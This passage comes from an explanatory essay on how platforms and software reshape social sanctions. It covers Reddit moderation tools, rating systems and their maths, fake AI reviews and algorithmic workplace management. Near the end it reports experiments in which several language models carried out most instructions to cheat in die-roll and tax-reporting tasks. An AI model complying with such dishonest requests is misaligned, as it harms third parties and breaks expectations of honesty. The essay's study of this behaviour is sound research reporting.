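In the home bakers' community, automatic removal might hide most disputes about the self-promotion rule from the moderators. If members flag 100 posts a month and one in seven leads to a dispute, the moderators have about 14 arguments a month about what the rule should mean. If a model removes all 100 posts and one author in ten complains, the moderators look at only ten posts, of which one or two would have divided them. Nadia may stop posting instead of complaining, and nobody will propose sharing on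 Fridays.

Neumann and colleagues also expect communities to reword rules to suit the model. "No self-promotion" works when moderators know the regulars. After the model has removed a few regulars' posts by mistake, the moderators might change the rule to "No links to a website the poster owns, unless the poster has made 20 comments in the past month". The model can apply the new rule more consistently, but the community has given up its original aim of keeping out people who care only about advertising. Some moderators may also keep their exact instructions secret to stop people getting around them, which would leave members unable to read the rules they have to follow.

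The moderators' rule is only one of the instructions the model receives. The model's developer and the platform can add others, which usually take priority. Reddit could therefore change how strictly a rule applies by switching to another model, without anyone in the community editing the rule.

The paper is short and reports no measurements, so these are predictions, and there are good counterarguments to some of them. Most automated removals on Reddit already come from crude filters. If Rules Hub took over only that work, it would take no judgement away from people and might spare them many corrections. In Alipour and colleagues' test, the best model scored 0.59 on cases where people had overruled a bot, nearly as high as its score on undisputed human decisions.

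The tool's logs could even improve the feedback. A list of every removal under one rule would clearly show patterns that a moderator who handles a few posts a day may never notice. Subreddit members can also still complain when a rule goes wrong, although not about posts they never saw.

Volunteers are also overworked. Researchers have found burnout and high turnover among them, and AI-generated posts add to their load. Many communities have responded with rules about AI-generated content. *AI Rules?* (2024) found that the number of subreddits with such rules had almost doubled in a year, often because members worried about quality and authenticity. Velasco (2026) reported in *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* that Reddit's open-source software community banned projects coded with AI in October 2026. A few volunteers can't inspect every project by hand, so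 a ban like this may work only if software does the first check. Moderators who don't have time to read posts also don't learn much from them.

The amount of feedback that remains therefore depends mainly on the setting moderators choose. If Rules Hub sends suspected breaches to the queue, people still see the doubtful cases and argue about them. Automatic removal saves the most time but hides the most cases, and tired volunteers have the strongest reason to choose it. A sensible compromise would be to remove obvious spam automatically and queue all other suspected breaches, along with a random sample of the removals.

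Researchers could test Neumann and colleagues' predictions as Rules Hub spreads by checking whether subreddits that use automatic removal revise their rules less often than similar ones that use the queue, and whether their rules become longer and more literal.

### Notes and apologies

Some tools automate part of the work but are designed to leave the verdict to people. On X, volunteers can propose a correction, called a Community Note, to a misleading post. Other volunteers rate the note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. A note with 200 favourable ratings from one political camp may stay hidden, while one with 30 from each side may appear. The post stays up, and the sanction is a public correction.

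Such agreement is slow and rare. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) reports that X displays a note on only 13.55% of the posts for which someone has proposed one, after an average of 26 hours. By then many people have seen the post.

Mohammadi and Yasseri tested whether AI could help people write better notes. They had 893 people write a note about a political post, gave each writer feedback from the language model GPT-4 and asked for a revision, leaving the writer to decide what to change. The feedback supported the note, argued against it or just restated it. Another 1,354 people, both Democrats and Republicans, rated the original and revised notes. Writers were less inclined to engage with the critical feedback, but those who did were the most likely to improve their notes.

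AI can also write the notes. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite an experiment in which people rated AI-written notes as more helpful than human ones about the same posts. In 2025, X began letting AI programs propose notes, while people continued to rate them. The raters keep the power to sanction, but their time is limited. If AI increased the number of proposed notes tenfold and the number of ratings stayed the same, each note would get a tenth as many ratings on average, and fewer notes might get enough to appear. Whoever runs the AI programs would also influence which posts the raters consider.

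ApoloBot helps people apologise to each other on Discord, a chat service where volunteers run their own communities. It follows a fixed script and contains no AI model. *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* (Doan and Seering, 2025) describes how it works. When one member insults another, a moderator uses the bot to mute the offender for a set time. The bot privately asks the victim whether they want an apology. If so, the bot tells the offender that a suitable apology could end the mute early. A moderator checks what the offender writes, and the victim decides whether to accept it. If anyone declines or time runs out, the mute continues.

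Offenders who want to talk again have a reason to fake remorse, so their apologies are weaker evidence of it than spontaneous ones. Such apologies can still help. One moderator who used the bot said members who apologised went back to treating each other normally, while those who waited out a mute often stayed hostile.

The evidence is thin because few moderators found a use for the bot. Doan and Seering interviewed 16 moderators but no victims or offenders. Six of the moderators installed the bot for four weeks, and only two of those used it. Moderators of very large communities thought the process was too slow, and in one community a rumour spread that the bot was collecting everyone's messages.

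### What a strike by moderators could still achieve

In 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge high fees to the outside apps that many people used to read and moderate the site. The developer of Apollo, one of the most popular, said its fees would be about $20 million a year. In June, moderators of more than 8,000 subreddits protested by closing them to the public, most for two days and some for longer.

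The blackout won only small concessions. Reddit exempted some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities and kept access free for many moderation tools, but it did not withdraw the charges. It also warned moderators who kept their subreddits closed that it could replace them. By November the protests had largely ended and many of the apps were gone, according to *Reddit developer platform add ons test* (2023).

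Moderators could put pressure on Reddit by changing a setting to lock members out, or by stopping work and letting spam and abuse pile up. In 2024 Reddit took away most of the first option, without needing AI, by requiring moderators to get its permission before making a public subreddit private. *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* reports that in 2025 Reddit also limited how many large subreddits one person could moderate. Reddit said it wanted to allow more diverse perspectives. The limit stops a few people from controlling many communities, but it also means that more people have to agree before a protest can spread.

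AI threatens the leverage that volunteer moderators have from being able to refuse to work. Alipour and colleagues cite an estimate that the volunteers' labour was worth at least $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's revenue in 2019. If that is roughly right, Reddit could probably have afforded paid replacements, but it would have struggled to find people who understood thousands of different communities and cared enough to do the job well. A model given the written rules and years of past decisions supplies some of that knowledge immediately.

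If Rules Hub had been able to run those subreddits in 2023, Reddit could have reopened them and waited. Users might have noticed worse decisions on local norms, but probably not a flood of spam. The participation constraint would then have been much weaker for the company, because it could have kept order without the moderators' consent. By Reddit's own account, though, the tool can't yet replace even AutoModerator.

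Wikipedia's editors are in a stronger position because they both write and police the articles. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, paused a trial of AI-generated article summaries soon after editors objected. Editors can also legally copy the whole encyclopedia and continue it elsewhere, as some Spanish-speaking editors did in 2002 when they feared Wikipedia would carry advertising.

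Reddit's members write what people come to read, so they could still hurt the company by refusing to post. But a few moderators could close a subreddit with millions of members, while a posting strike would need a large share of those members to join in.

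## Ratings as sanctions added up by algorithms

Unlike Reddit's moderators, who can debate a post before deciding what to do with it, customers who rate a driver, an online seller or a freelancer usually never meet each other. Each leaves a rating, often just a number of stars, and software combines the ratings into a score that may determine who gets more work. This is a reputation system, and it lets strangers share the kind of knowledge that merchant guilds and diamond dealers kept among themselves.

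### How separate ratings become one score

The platform decides who may rate, what to ask, how much each answer counts and what happens to people with low scores. eBay lets only the buyer and seller in a completed sale rate each other. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studies a freelance marketplace that asks employers to score six aspects of a worker's performance. Skills and quality of work count for 20% each, and availability, punctuality, communication and cooperation for 15% each. The marketplace then weights each project by its price, so an employer who spent $5,000 has 100 times as much influence on the worker's score as one who spent $50.

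Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a way of combining ratings that has a basis in statistics. If a seller has $r$ good ratings and $s$ bad ones, the estimated chance that the next sale will go well is:

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The added numbers have the same effect as starting everyone with one good and one bad rating. A seller with no ratings scores 0.5, and a seller with seven good ratings and one bad rating scores 0.8.

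Suppose a buyer gives a bad rating to a newcomer who has two good ones. The newcomer's score falls from 0.75 to 0.60. If the buyer gives a bad rating for the same complaint to a seller with 200 good ratings, that seller's score falls from 0.995 to 0.990. The newcomer loses about 30 times as much for the same breach. This difference is sensible for predicting how a seller will behave, because three sales provide much less evidence than 201, but it makes the sanction lopsided, and the buyer chose neither penalty.

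Jøsang and Ismail also let the platform give older ratings less weight. If a rating loses a tenth of its weight each time a new one arrives, a perfect record, however long, never counts for more than ten good ratings. One bad rating then lowers the established seller's score from 0.92 to 0.83. The platform can also give more weight to ratings from raters with good reputations, or to ratings of expensive purchases. Each option is defensible, and each changes how much one customer's complaint lowers a seller's score.

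### What a good record is worth

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which an established dealer sold matched pairs of batches of vintage postcards. He sold one batch of each pair under his usual name, which had a score above 2,000, and the other under a new name with little or no feedback. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more to the established name. The estimate is imprecise, and some bidders had bought from the dealer before, so his public score may not explain the whole difference.

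The researchers then gave three of the new names one or two negative ratings and offered 35 more pairs. Fourteen batches sold under the names with negative ratings and 16 under the names without, at about the same prices. Under the beta formula, one negative rating lowers the score of a seller with 12 positive ones from 0.93 to 0.87.

The test was small enough to miss a moderate effect, but Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never saw the negative ratings. eBay displayed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and buyers had to click to see more. The researchers cite Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003.

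### When four stars count against a driver

Many people use four stars out of five to mean "good". According to internal charts that Business Insider published in 2015, Uber drivers whose average fell below 4.6 risked losing access to the app, and 2–3% of drivers were below that threshold.

With a cut-off of 4.6, a four-star rating is 0.6 below the cut-off and a five-star rating is 0.4 above it. If 55 passengers give a driver five stars and 45 give four, the average is 4.55, and the driver is at risk even though every passenger was pleased. A single one-star rating is 3.6 below the cut-off, so the driver needs nine five-star ratings to make up for it.

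Passengers see a scale with a midpoint of three stars, but the platform treats anything below 4.6 as a failure. Passengers who know this tend to give five stars. Filippas and colleagues cite a study of Chicago in early 2017, which found that nearly 90% of trips on UberX, Uber's standard service, received a perfect rating.

### Why ratings rise over time

On the freelance marketplace, the share of workers receiving a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. To check whether the work had improved, Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the written comments. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. They estimate that more than half of the overall rise came from employers lowering their standards.

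The marketplace had also begun asking employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave the worker at least four stars.

Employers may have feared an angry worker, or they may not have wanted to damage someone's prospects. The marketplace unintentionally tested these explanations after ten months, when it began showing future employers each worker's average private rating. It combined ratings in batches, so workers generally couldn't tell who had given which. Private ratings started to rise immediately, although the written comments changed little. Since employers had little reason to fear retaliation, reluctance to harm workers' prospects is the better explanation.

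This mercy is a form of enforcement discretion, but the scoring system partly defeats it. As more workers get five stars, a four-star rating looks worse to future employers and does the worker more harm. Employers who want to be kind then have to give five stars, which makes four look worse still.

Guests who don't leave reviews add to the problem. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) describes an experiment in which Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to half of the guests who had gone many days without reviewing their stay. The offer raised the review rate by 70% and lowered the share of five-star reviews by eight percentage points, which suggests that guests with lukewarm opinions had not been leaving reviews.

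A platform may have little reason to fix this. *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?* argues that Airbnb can profit when every adequate listing has five stars, because customers then consider more of its listings worth booking. On this analysis, the lack of detail harms customers on average, even if they know exactly how good a listing has to be to get five stars.

### Retaliation and hidden reviews

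In the encyclopedia entry *Engineering cooperation*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels treat a bad rating as a kind of altruistic punishment. The rater spends effort to warn future customers, and the person rated may take revenge, which eBay's original system made easy. The risk of revenge discourages punishment, as it did in Nikiforakis's public goods games.

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left feedback about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left it after 49% of sales, but both did so after 64%. When both left critical feedback, the seller's came second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who gave a negative rating after receiving one typically did so within a day. Some may have had a genuine grievance, but the order and speed suggest that many were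 retaliating.

Retaliation also gave sellers something to bargain with. Ratings could be withdrawn if both sides agreed, so a seller could answer a negative rating with another and then offer to cancel both. In *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets*, a later laboratory experiment, Bolton, Breuer and colleagues found that letting each side withdraw its own rating without the other's agreement reduced this incentive to retaliate and improved cooperation.

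eBay first added detailed ratings that only buyers could give, and showed sellers only the averages. In 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings at all. Buyers' ratings of sellers subsequently improved. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that sellers with poor ratings before the change tended to get better ones afterwards, though still worse than other sellers' ratings. They attribute the improvement mainly to sellers behaving better, since the change did not drive more of them off the site.

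Airbnb kept reviews in both directions but ran an experiment in hiding them temporarily. Some hosts and guests could read each other's reviews immediately, as before, while others could read them only after both had written one or the deadline had passed. Hiding the reviews cut guests' one-star ratings of hosts by 31%, probably because fewer guests were retaliating. Both sides also felt freer to criticise, and the share of reviews with negative text rose by 12% among guests and 17% among hosts.

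The more honest reviews had little visible effect on the market. Guests' average rating of hosts fell by just 0.25%, and *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports that the change did not reduce the problem of low-quality participants on Airbnb. Protecting people who punish helps produce accurate judgments, but those judgments also have to change what other people do.

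### Prejudice in the scores

Anikó Hannák and colleagues compared workers' profiles on two freelance sites, TaskRabbit and Fiverr, in 2017. Customers gave lower ratings to workers who appeared to be Black, even after the researchers accounted for other information on the profiles. On TaskRabbit, women had fewer reviews than men with similar experience, and a short record makes each bad rating more damaging. The researchers couldn't observe the quality of the work.

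A 2015 experiment with online teaching came closer to holding quality constant. Lillian MacNell and colleagues had a male and a female instructor each teach one group under their own name and a second group under the other instructor's name. Students rated both instructors higher when they thought the instructor was a man. Only 43 students took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Alex Rosenblat and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that US employers can't lawfully dismiss workers because customers dislike their race, but that a company can produce the same result by dismissing workers with low ratings. Software that applies the same cut-off to everyone would still pass on the customers' prejudice, even if no manager shares or notices it.

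A simpler rating scale can reduce the damage. Tristan Botelho and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 on a home-repair platform that linked workers' pay to their ratings. When the platform used five stars, customers rated non-white workers slightly lower, and these workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned for the same work. The rating gap disappeared after the platform switched to thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers argue that a simple choice makes customers ask whether the job was good or bad, while five stars leave room for small, prejudiced deductions. Customers were probably no less prejudiced after the switch, but they could no longer express their prejudice through small differences in ratings.

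### AI that writes, summarises and removes reviews

Language models can write convincing reviews from customers who don't exist. In 2025, Weiyao Meng and colleagues asked people to tell genuine product reviews from AI-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the language models the researchers tested did no better. Platforms therefore need evidence beyond the text, such as which accounts post together and whether the reviewer bought anything.

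Under the beta formula, a plumber with 20 genuine good reviews and five genuine bad ones scores 0.78. Fifty fake good reviews that the platform's filter missed would raise the score to 0.92. If the filter instead mistook three of the bad reviews for fakes and deleted them, the score would rise to 0.88. In both cases, the plumber would escape part of the sanction that real customers imposed.

Much of this filtering is automatic. The review site Trustpilot says it removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024 and that software detected 90% of them. Outsiders can't easily check how many of the removed reviews were genuine. Businesses also get real reviews taken down through defamation complaints. In Germany, Google has begun to show roughly how many reviews it has removed from a business's page after such complaints, so readers at least learn that some criticism is missing.

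US regulators have been inconsistent about AI tools that can write fake reviews. A Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. That year the agency also acted against Rytr, a company whose writing assistant could generate detailed reviews from very little input, but it set aside its order against the company in December 2025.

AI summaries may change the verdict of reviews even when every review is genuine. Abeer Alessa and colleagues found in 2025 that language models changed the tone of the original text in more than a fifth of summaries. In their experiment with 70 people, participants said they would buy a product 84% of the time after reading an AI summary of a review, and 52% of the time after reading the original. The experiment measured stated intentions, not purchases. A summary that softens complaints would weaken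 the sanction even if all the original reviews remained available.

Merchants can also use AI to write their product listings, and the AI may invent claims. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) designs an automatic penalty for this. In its model, the harm depends on the share of added claims that are unsupported and on the number of buyers who see them, which grows with the merchant's reputation. The platform can't check the claims directly, so it relies on the rate at which buyers complain. This rate is imperfect because some misled buyers stay silent and some satisfied ones complain. The platform therefore ignores complaints below a level it sets, and varies the severity of the penalty with the merchant's reputation.

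### When merchants dispute a bad review

On Dianping, a Chinese review site, users can vote on disputes between customers and merchants. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) used 100 of these disputes to test what sways the people who judge them. They added phrases such as "This is the platform's rule" to one side's statement without changing the facts. Fifty people each judged 70 cases.

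Half of the participants worked without help. They showed no significant preference for either side in the original disputes, though the result was borderline. Five kinds of addition moved them towards the merchant: citing a rule, threatening consequences, mentioning compensation, using technical language and padding the text. The first three did so even when the customer used them. One participant thought a merchant's threat sounded official, while a customer's was just an expression of emotion.

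The other half also saw a suggestion that supposedly came from AI, but researchers had written it based on the verdicts and reasons of Dianping's own users. They still tended to move towards the merchant, but less than the unaided group did for every kind of addition except citing a rule. Compared with that group, they sided with the customer 12 percentage points more often after a threat, for example, but with the merchant 8 points more often when one side cited a rule. They also trusted web links more, even though the links led nowhere. Some assumed that the AI had already checked the rules and links.

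The unaided group saw no suggestions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good advice from that of the "AI" label. The participants were few, mostly young and well educated, and a real language model might give worse advice. The result still matters for reputation systems. Merchants know the platform's rules far better than customers do, so if assisted moderators give cited rules extra weight, merchants will find it easier to get criticism removed.

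### Social credit in China

In his 2023 book *Social Credit*, Vincent Brussee describes China's social credit system as a patchwork of schemes run by different authorities, much of it low-tech and concerned with whether businesses follow regulations. The government does not calculate a single national score for every citizen, although popular accounts often say it does.

China's best-known national penalty for individuals is a court blacklist of people who have failed to obey a judgment, usually by not paying a debt they could afford. People on the list can't buy plane tickets or travel on high-speed trains, among other restrictions. Some cities have experimented with points for residents. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started everyone at 1,000 and added or deducted points for conduct such as volunteering or traffic offences. Since 2021 the central government has published lists that limit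 what local authorities may record and punish.

These schemes can be harsh, and being blacklisted can affect unrelated parts of someone's life. Their judgments come mainly from courts and officials, whereas an Uber score consists almost entirely of ordinary people's opinions. In both cases, an organisation attaches consequences to a record, and the people who supplied the record may not have foreseen them.

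### What raters still control

A reputation system needs people to rate, and most do so without pay. If passengers thought a cut-off was too harsh, they could give every driver five stars, and nobody would fall below it. The freelance marketplace's inflated ratings suggest that many people already do something similar. So the participation constraint in Hadfield and Weingast's model still partly applies.

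The platform can get around raters' reluctance to punish. If it removed the 3% of drivers with the lowest scores, just as many would be removed even if passengers rated every driver generously. It can also use information that customers never meant as a rating. Researchers at eBay have used software to detect unhappy buyers from their messages to sellers. A buyer might complain privately, accept an apology and decide against a bad rating, but the platform could still count the complaint against the seller.

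People therefore still supply most of the judgments, but the platform decides their consequences. This gives raters less control than a neighbour who can choose between a frown and a public scolding. Raters can express disapproval, but they can't match the penalty to the breach if they don't know what the penalty is.

A platform could give passengers back some control over how severely drivers are punished by telling them what a low rating may do to the driver, or by asking directly whether a problem should count towards removal. It could test either change on a random half of its passengers. If that half gave far fewer low ratings than the other half but reported just as many problems, ordinary ratings must have been leading to harsher punishment than passengers wanted.

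## Software that replaces coworkers' norms and supervisors' discretion

Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, can take decisions away from coworkers and supervisors. In factories, coworkers set limits on how fast anyone should work, and supervisors chose which broken rules to ignore. They usually knew what the penalties were because they imposed them themselves, whereas passengers who give a driver four stars often don't know what penalty may follow.

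### How norms worked on the shop floor

From November 1931 to May 1932, researchers watched 14 men build telephone switching equipment in the "bank wiring room" of the Hawthorne Works, a factory near Chicago. Pay depended partly on the whole group's output, which gave the men a reason to push each other to work faster. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson reported in *Management and the Worker* (1939) that the men instead agreed that wiring two units was a fair day's work. They called a man who did much more a "rate buster" and one who did much less a "chiseler". They also punched offenders on the upper arm, which they called "binging".

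The men feared that higher output would lead the company to cut the rate or lay people off. Roethlisberger and Dickson thought this fear had little basis in the men's own experience.

The sociologist Donald Roy found a similar limit when he worked as a drill operator in 1944 and 1945. His paper *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) describes men on piece rates who kept their earnings to about $1.25 an hour, even on easy jobs. Suppose a job paid 5 cents a piece, so that 25 pieces an hour earned $1.25. A man who made 40 would earn $2.00, but management might notice and cut the rate to 3 cents. Everyone would then have to make 42 pieces an hour to earn $1.25.

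Coworkers can also push each other to work faster. In *Peers at Work* (2009), Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti used scanner records from an American supermarket chain to measure how quickly cashiers worked. The cashiers earned an hourly wage, so a slow one lost no pay and left more customers for the others. Working alongside colleagues who were 10% more productive raised a cashier's own speed by about 1.5%. Cashiers sped up when a fast colleague stood behind them and could see them, but not when the colleague stood in front. This suggests that they were responding to being seen rather than copying a good example.

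Supervisors influenced work differently, by choosing when to enforce the rules. At a gypsum plant that Alvin Gouldner studied in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), they let workers clock in a little late, take plasterboard home and use company tools for their own repairs. Workers responded with goodwill and cooperation. When a new manager began applying the rules strictly, workers felt that he had broken an understanding, and Gouldner traced a later wildcat strike partly to their resentment.

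### Whose interests these norms served

The output limits protected slower workers and perhaps the piece rate, but the lost production hurt the employer and its customers. The cashiers' norm helped the employer, the customers and any colleague who would otherwise have had to serve a longer queue.

Some workplace norms endanger outsiders who have no say in them. Joseph Bensman and Israel Gerver described one at an aircraft factory in *Crime and Punishment in the Factory* (1963). When a bolt didn't line up with its nut, assemblers secretly cut new threads with a tool called a tap. This could weaken the joint and put the people who would fly in the plane at risk. The company could dismiss anyone who did it, but foremen and inspectors tolerated discreet use of the tap because it kept production on schedule.

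Workers also enforced norms against other workers. In August 1944, thousands of white transit employees in Philadelphia went on strike because the company had begun training eight Black employees to drive trams. The strike ended only after the US government sent in the army. Like buyer C in Hadfield and Weingast's market, the Black employees needed protection from people who did not need their cooperation.

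### From assigning work to dismissal

In an older warehouse, a foreman might have given lighter work to someone with a bad back, or two coworkers might have swapped jobs. Now a handheld scanner can show each worker which item to fetch next, and a ride-hailing app selects which driver to offer a trip, so there isn't much room for informal swaps in either job.

Measurement further reduces coworkers' influence. The Hawthorne men hid uneven output by reporting more than they had made on some days and less on others, but a scanner records every item. France's data protection regulator found that software in Amazon's French warehouses flagged scanners idle for ten minutes or more, shorter interruptions, and items scanned too quickly, meaning less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.

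The software then uses these records to score each worker against a target, and the choice of target determines whether coworkers can still protect each other by agreeing to limit their pace. If the target is last month's average, a group that slows down together will lower the next target. But if the software warns the slowest 5% every week, slowing down together won't reduce the number of warnings. The agreement then protects nobody, because each worker can avoid a warning only by working faster than someone else.

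Supervisors lose most of their say when software issues the warnings. In a letter The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated productivity warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. One warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said managers could override the system, but a supervisor who cancels a warning leaves a record and may have to justify the decision.

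Uber went further and automated the penalties. Between 2018 and 2022, it used software to track driving behaviour and customers' ratings, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The software suspended a driver's account if it flagged possible fraud or too low a rating, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. The Dutch data protection authority found that no human intervened in these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French regulator that had received the drivers' complaint.

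Such systems can make many mistakes. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Companies later cleared nearly half of those workers, who had lost access to their work in the meantime. The survey may not represent all platform workers.

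### How many employers use it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the best international figures in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), based on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. Its summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90% of managers in the United States said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%.

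These figures cover far more than automated discipline, because the survey also counted ordinary scheduling software and tools that only collect data, whether or not they used AI. Across the six countries, 14% of firms had tools to penalize poor performance and 23% had tools to reward good performance.

The survey covered managers but not workers. Sixty per cent of the managers said the software improved their decisions, partly because it gave them more autonomy. This suggests that software doesn't simply remove managers' discretion, although mid-level managers may gain freedom that front-line supervisors lose. Nearly two-thirds of users also had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's reasoning.

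### Effects on helping, trust and turnover

Suppose a warehouse worker spends 12 minutes showing a new colleague where things are. A supervisor who saw this might thank her, but her scanner records only 12 minutes without a scan. If that gap counts against her, she has a reason not to help next time.

People may become less helpful even without such a penalty. Armin Granulo and colleagues found in 2024 that people managed by algorithms felt less motivated to help coworkers than people managed by humans. The researchers think this is because algorithmic management leads people to see their colleagues more as objects.

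*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* discusses an experiment on automation and reciprocity from outside the workplace. Hirokazu Shirado and colleagues (2023) had 150 pairs of people remotely drive robotic vehicles towards each other on a narrow road, where someone had to give way. Automatic braking made people give way more often. People who had to settle the conflict themselves learned to cooperate, but those whose automatic steering avoided the collision for them did not develop the habit of taking turns, even after the researchers switched the steering off. This supports the broader worry about automated enforcement, although the participants were strangers in a short game rather than colleagues.

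In four experiments, David Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) compared monitoring by algorithms with monitoring by people. Participants monitored by an algorithm felt they had less autonomy and criticised the monitoring more. In two experiments where participants had to generate ideas, those monitored by an algorithm also performed worse. But much of the extra resistance disappeared when the researchers told participants that the algorithm was meant to help them improve, not to evaluate them.

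Monitoring may also help employers less than they hope. Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers in a 2023 meta-analysis and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance on average, though it slightly increased stress. But results vary between workplaces. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee reported in 2015 that when 392 American restaurants installed software that detected theft by staff, theft fell and revenue rose by about 7%. Most of the gain came from existing staff changing their behaviour rather than from the restaurants replacing them.

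Good evidence on turnover is scarcer, since many studies ask people whether they intend to quit but don't check whether they do. In a well-known 2023 working paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-service agents were less likely to leave after their employer gave them an AI assistant. That assistant suggested replies that agents could ignore, so the result is weak evidence about software that issues warnings.

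### The case that software curbs favouritism

A supervisor who is free to overlook breaches can choose to do so only for friends. Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul measured favouritism by managers on a British fruit farm in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace* (2009). Managers on a fixed wage gave more help to pickers they had social ties with, such as those of the same nationality, regardless of the pickers' ability. This help raised the favoured pickers' output and therefore their pay.

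Software that assigned the best rows of fruit at random would have prevented some of this favoritism. A worker can also use an accurate record of her output to defend herself against a supervisor who dislikes her. The farm instead paid managers a bonus based on total output. The managers then helped the most able pickers, whether or not those pickers were their friends, and productivity rose.

In the OECD survey, American managers commonly thought software reduces bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or a net increase. Software can pass on prejudice from customers' ratings, and a uniform target can be unfair even without prejudice. If everyone must fetch 100 items an hour, a pregnant worker who needs more breaks will get more warnings.

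The case for software is therefore strongest where the relevant facts are easy to record, such as in sharing out popular shifts. The decision to warn or dismiss someone often depends partly on why they broke a rule, which scanners don't record. Supervisors could keep the power to excuse breaches in those cases, while the employer checks the log for signs that they excuse only their friends.

### When people tell machines to cheat

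A supervisor can also refuse an order from above. For *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments in four main studies to test what happens to such orders and refusals when machines do the work.

In the first study, 597 people rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had a machine report for them. They gave it instructions in one of three ways:

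- Some wrote a rule stating which number to report for each roll.
- Some chose one of three sets of examples to train it on: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes.
- Some set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75% with the rule, 50% with the examples and 15% with the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same. The researchers suggest that people like to think of themselves as honest, and a vague goal lets them profit from cheating without asking for it.

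The third study compared machines with human agents. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both, and by their own account about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. They didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Many of the 975 human agents, however, reported honestly, even though they lost money by disobeying.

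The fourth study replaced the die task with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income for a 35% tax that would go to the Red Cross. This time they asked machines to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human agents. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, while machines complied with about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

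Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings, and found that an explicit ban on misreporting the die helped more than a general reminder about honesty. The ban worked best at the end of the user's own instructions. An employer's software would need a similar ban for every kind of cheating someone might request, and the person making the request may also write the instructions.

Setting the dial resembles setting a target for algorithmic management. A manager who raises the target for deliveries per hour never has to tell anyone to skip breaks or speed. But the experiments involved small sums and no coworkers, and the models are old by late 2026 standards, so current ones might refuse more often. People don't reliably refuse either, since the foremen at the aircraft factory went along with the forbidden tap. Köbis and colleagues add that instructions to machines may leave more evidence,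 which could help investigators.

### How workers regain some control

Workers kept apart by an app can still agree on norms in online groups. In a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash urged each other to refuse any order that paid less than $7, because the app would often offer a refused order again at a higher price. This norm resembles the limit in Roy's machine shop, except that the couriers were trying to raise a rate rather than protect one. But they couldn't easily see who accepted a low-paying order.

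Others have found ways around the software. In 2019, drivers waiting at an airport near Washington turned off their apps together just before flights landed, so the software would detect a shortage and raise fares. The next year, couriers near Chicago hung phones in trees outside a grocery store to get orders before their rivals did. The first trick took money from passengers and the second took it from other couriers, so these practices don't always benefit more people than the old ones did.

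Software can also punish people for acting together. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even for illness or a strike.

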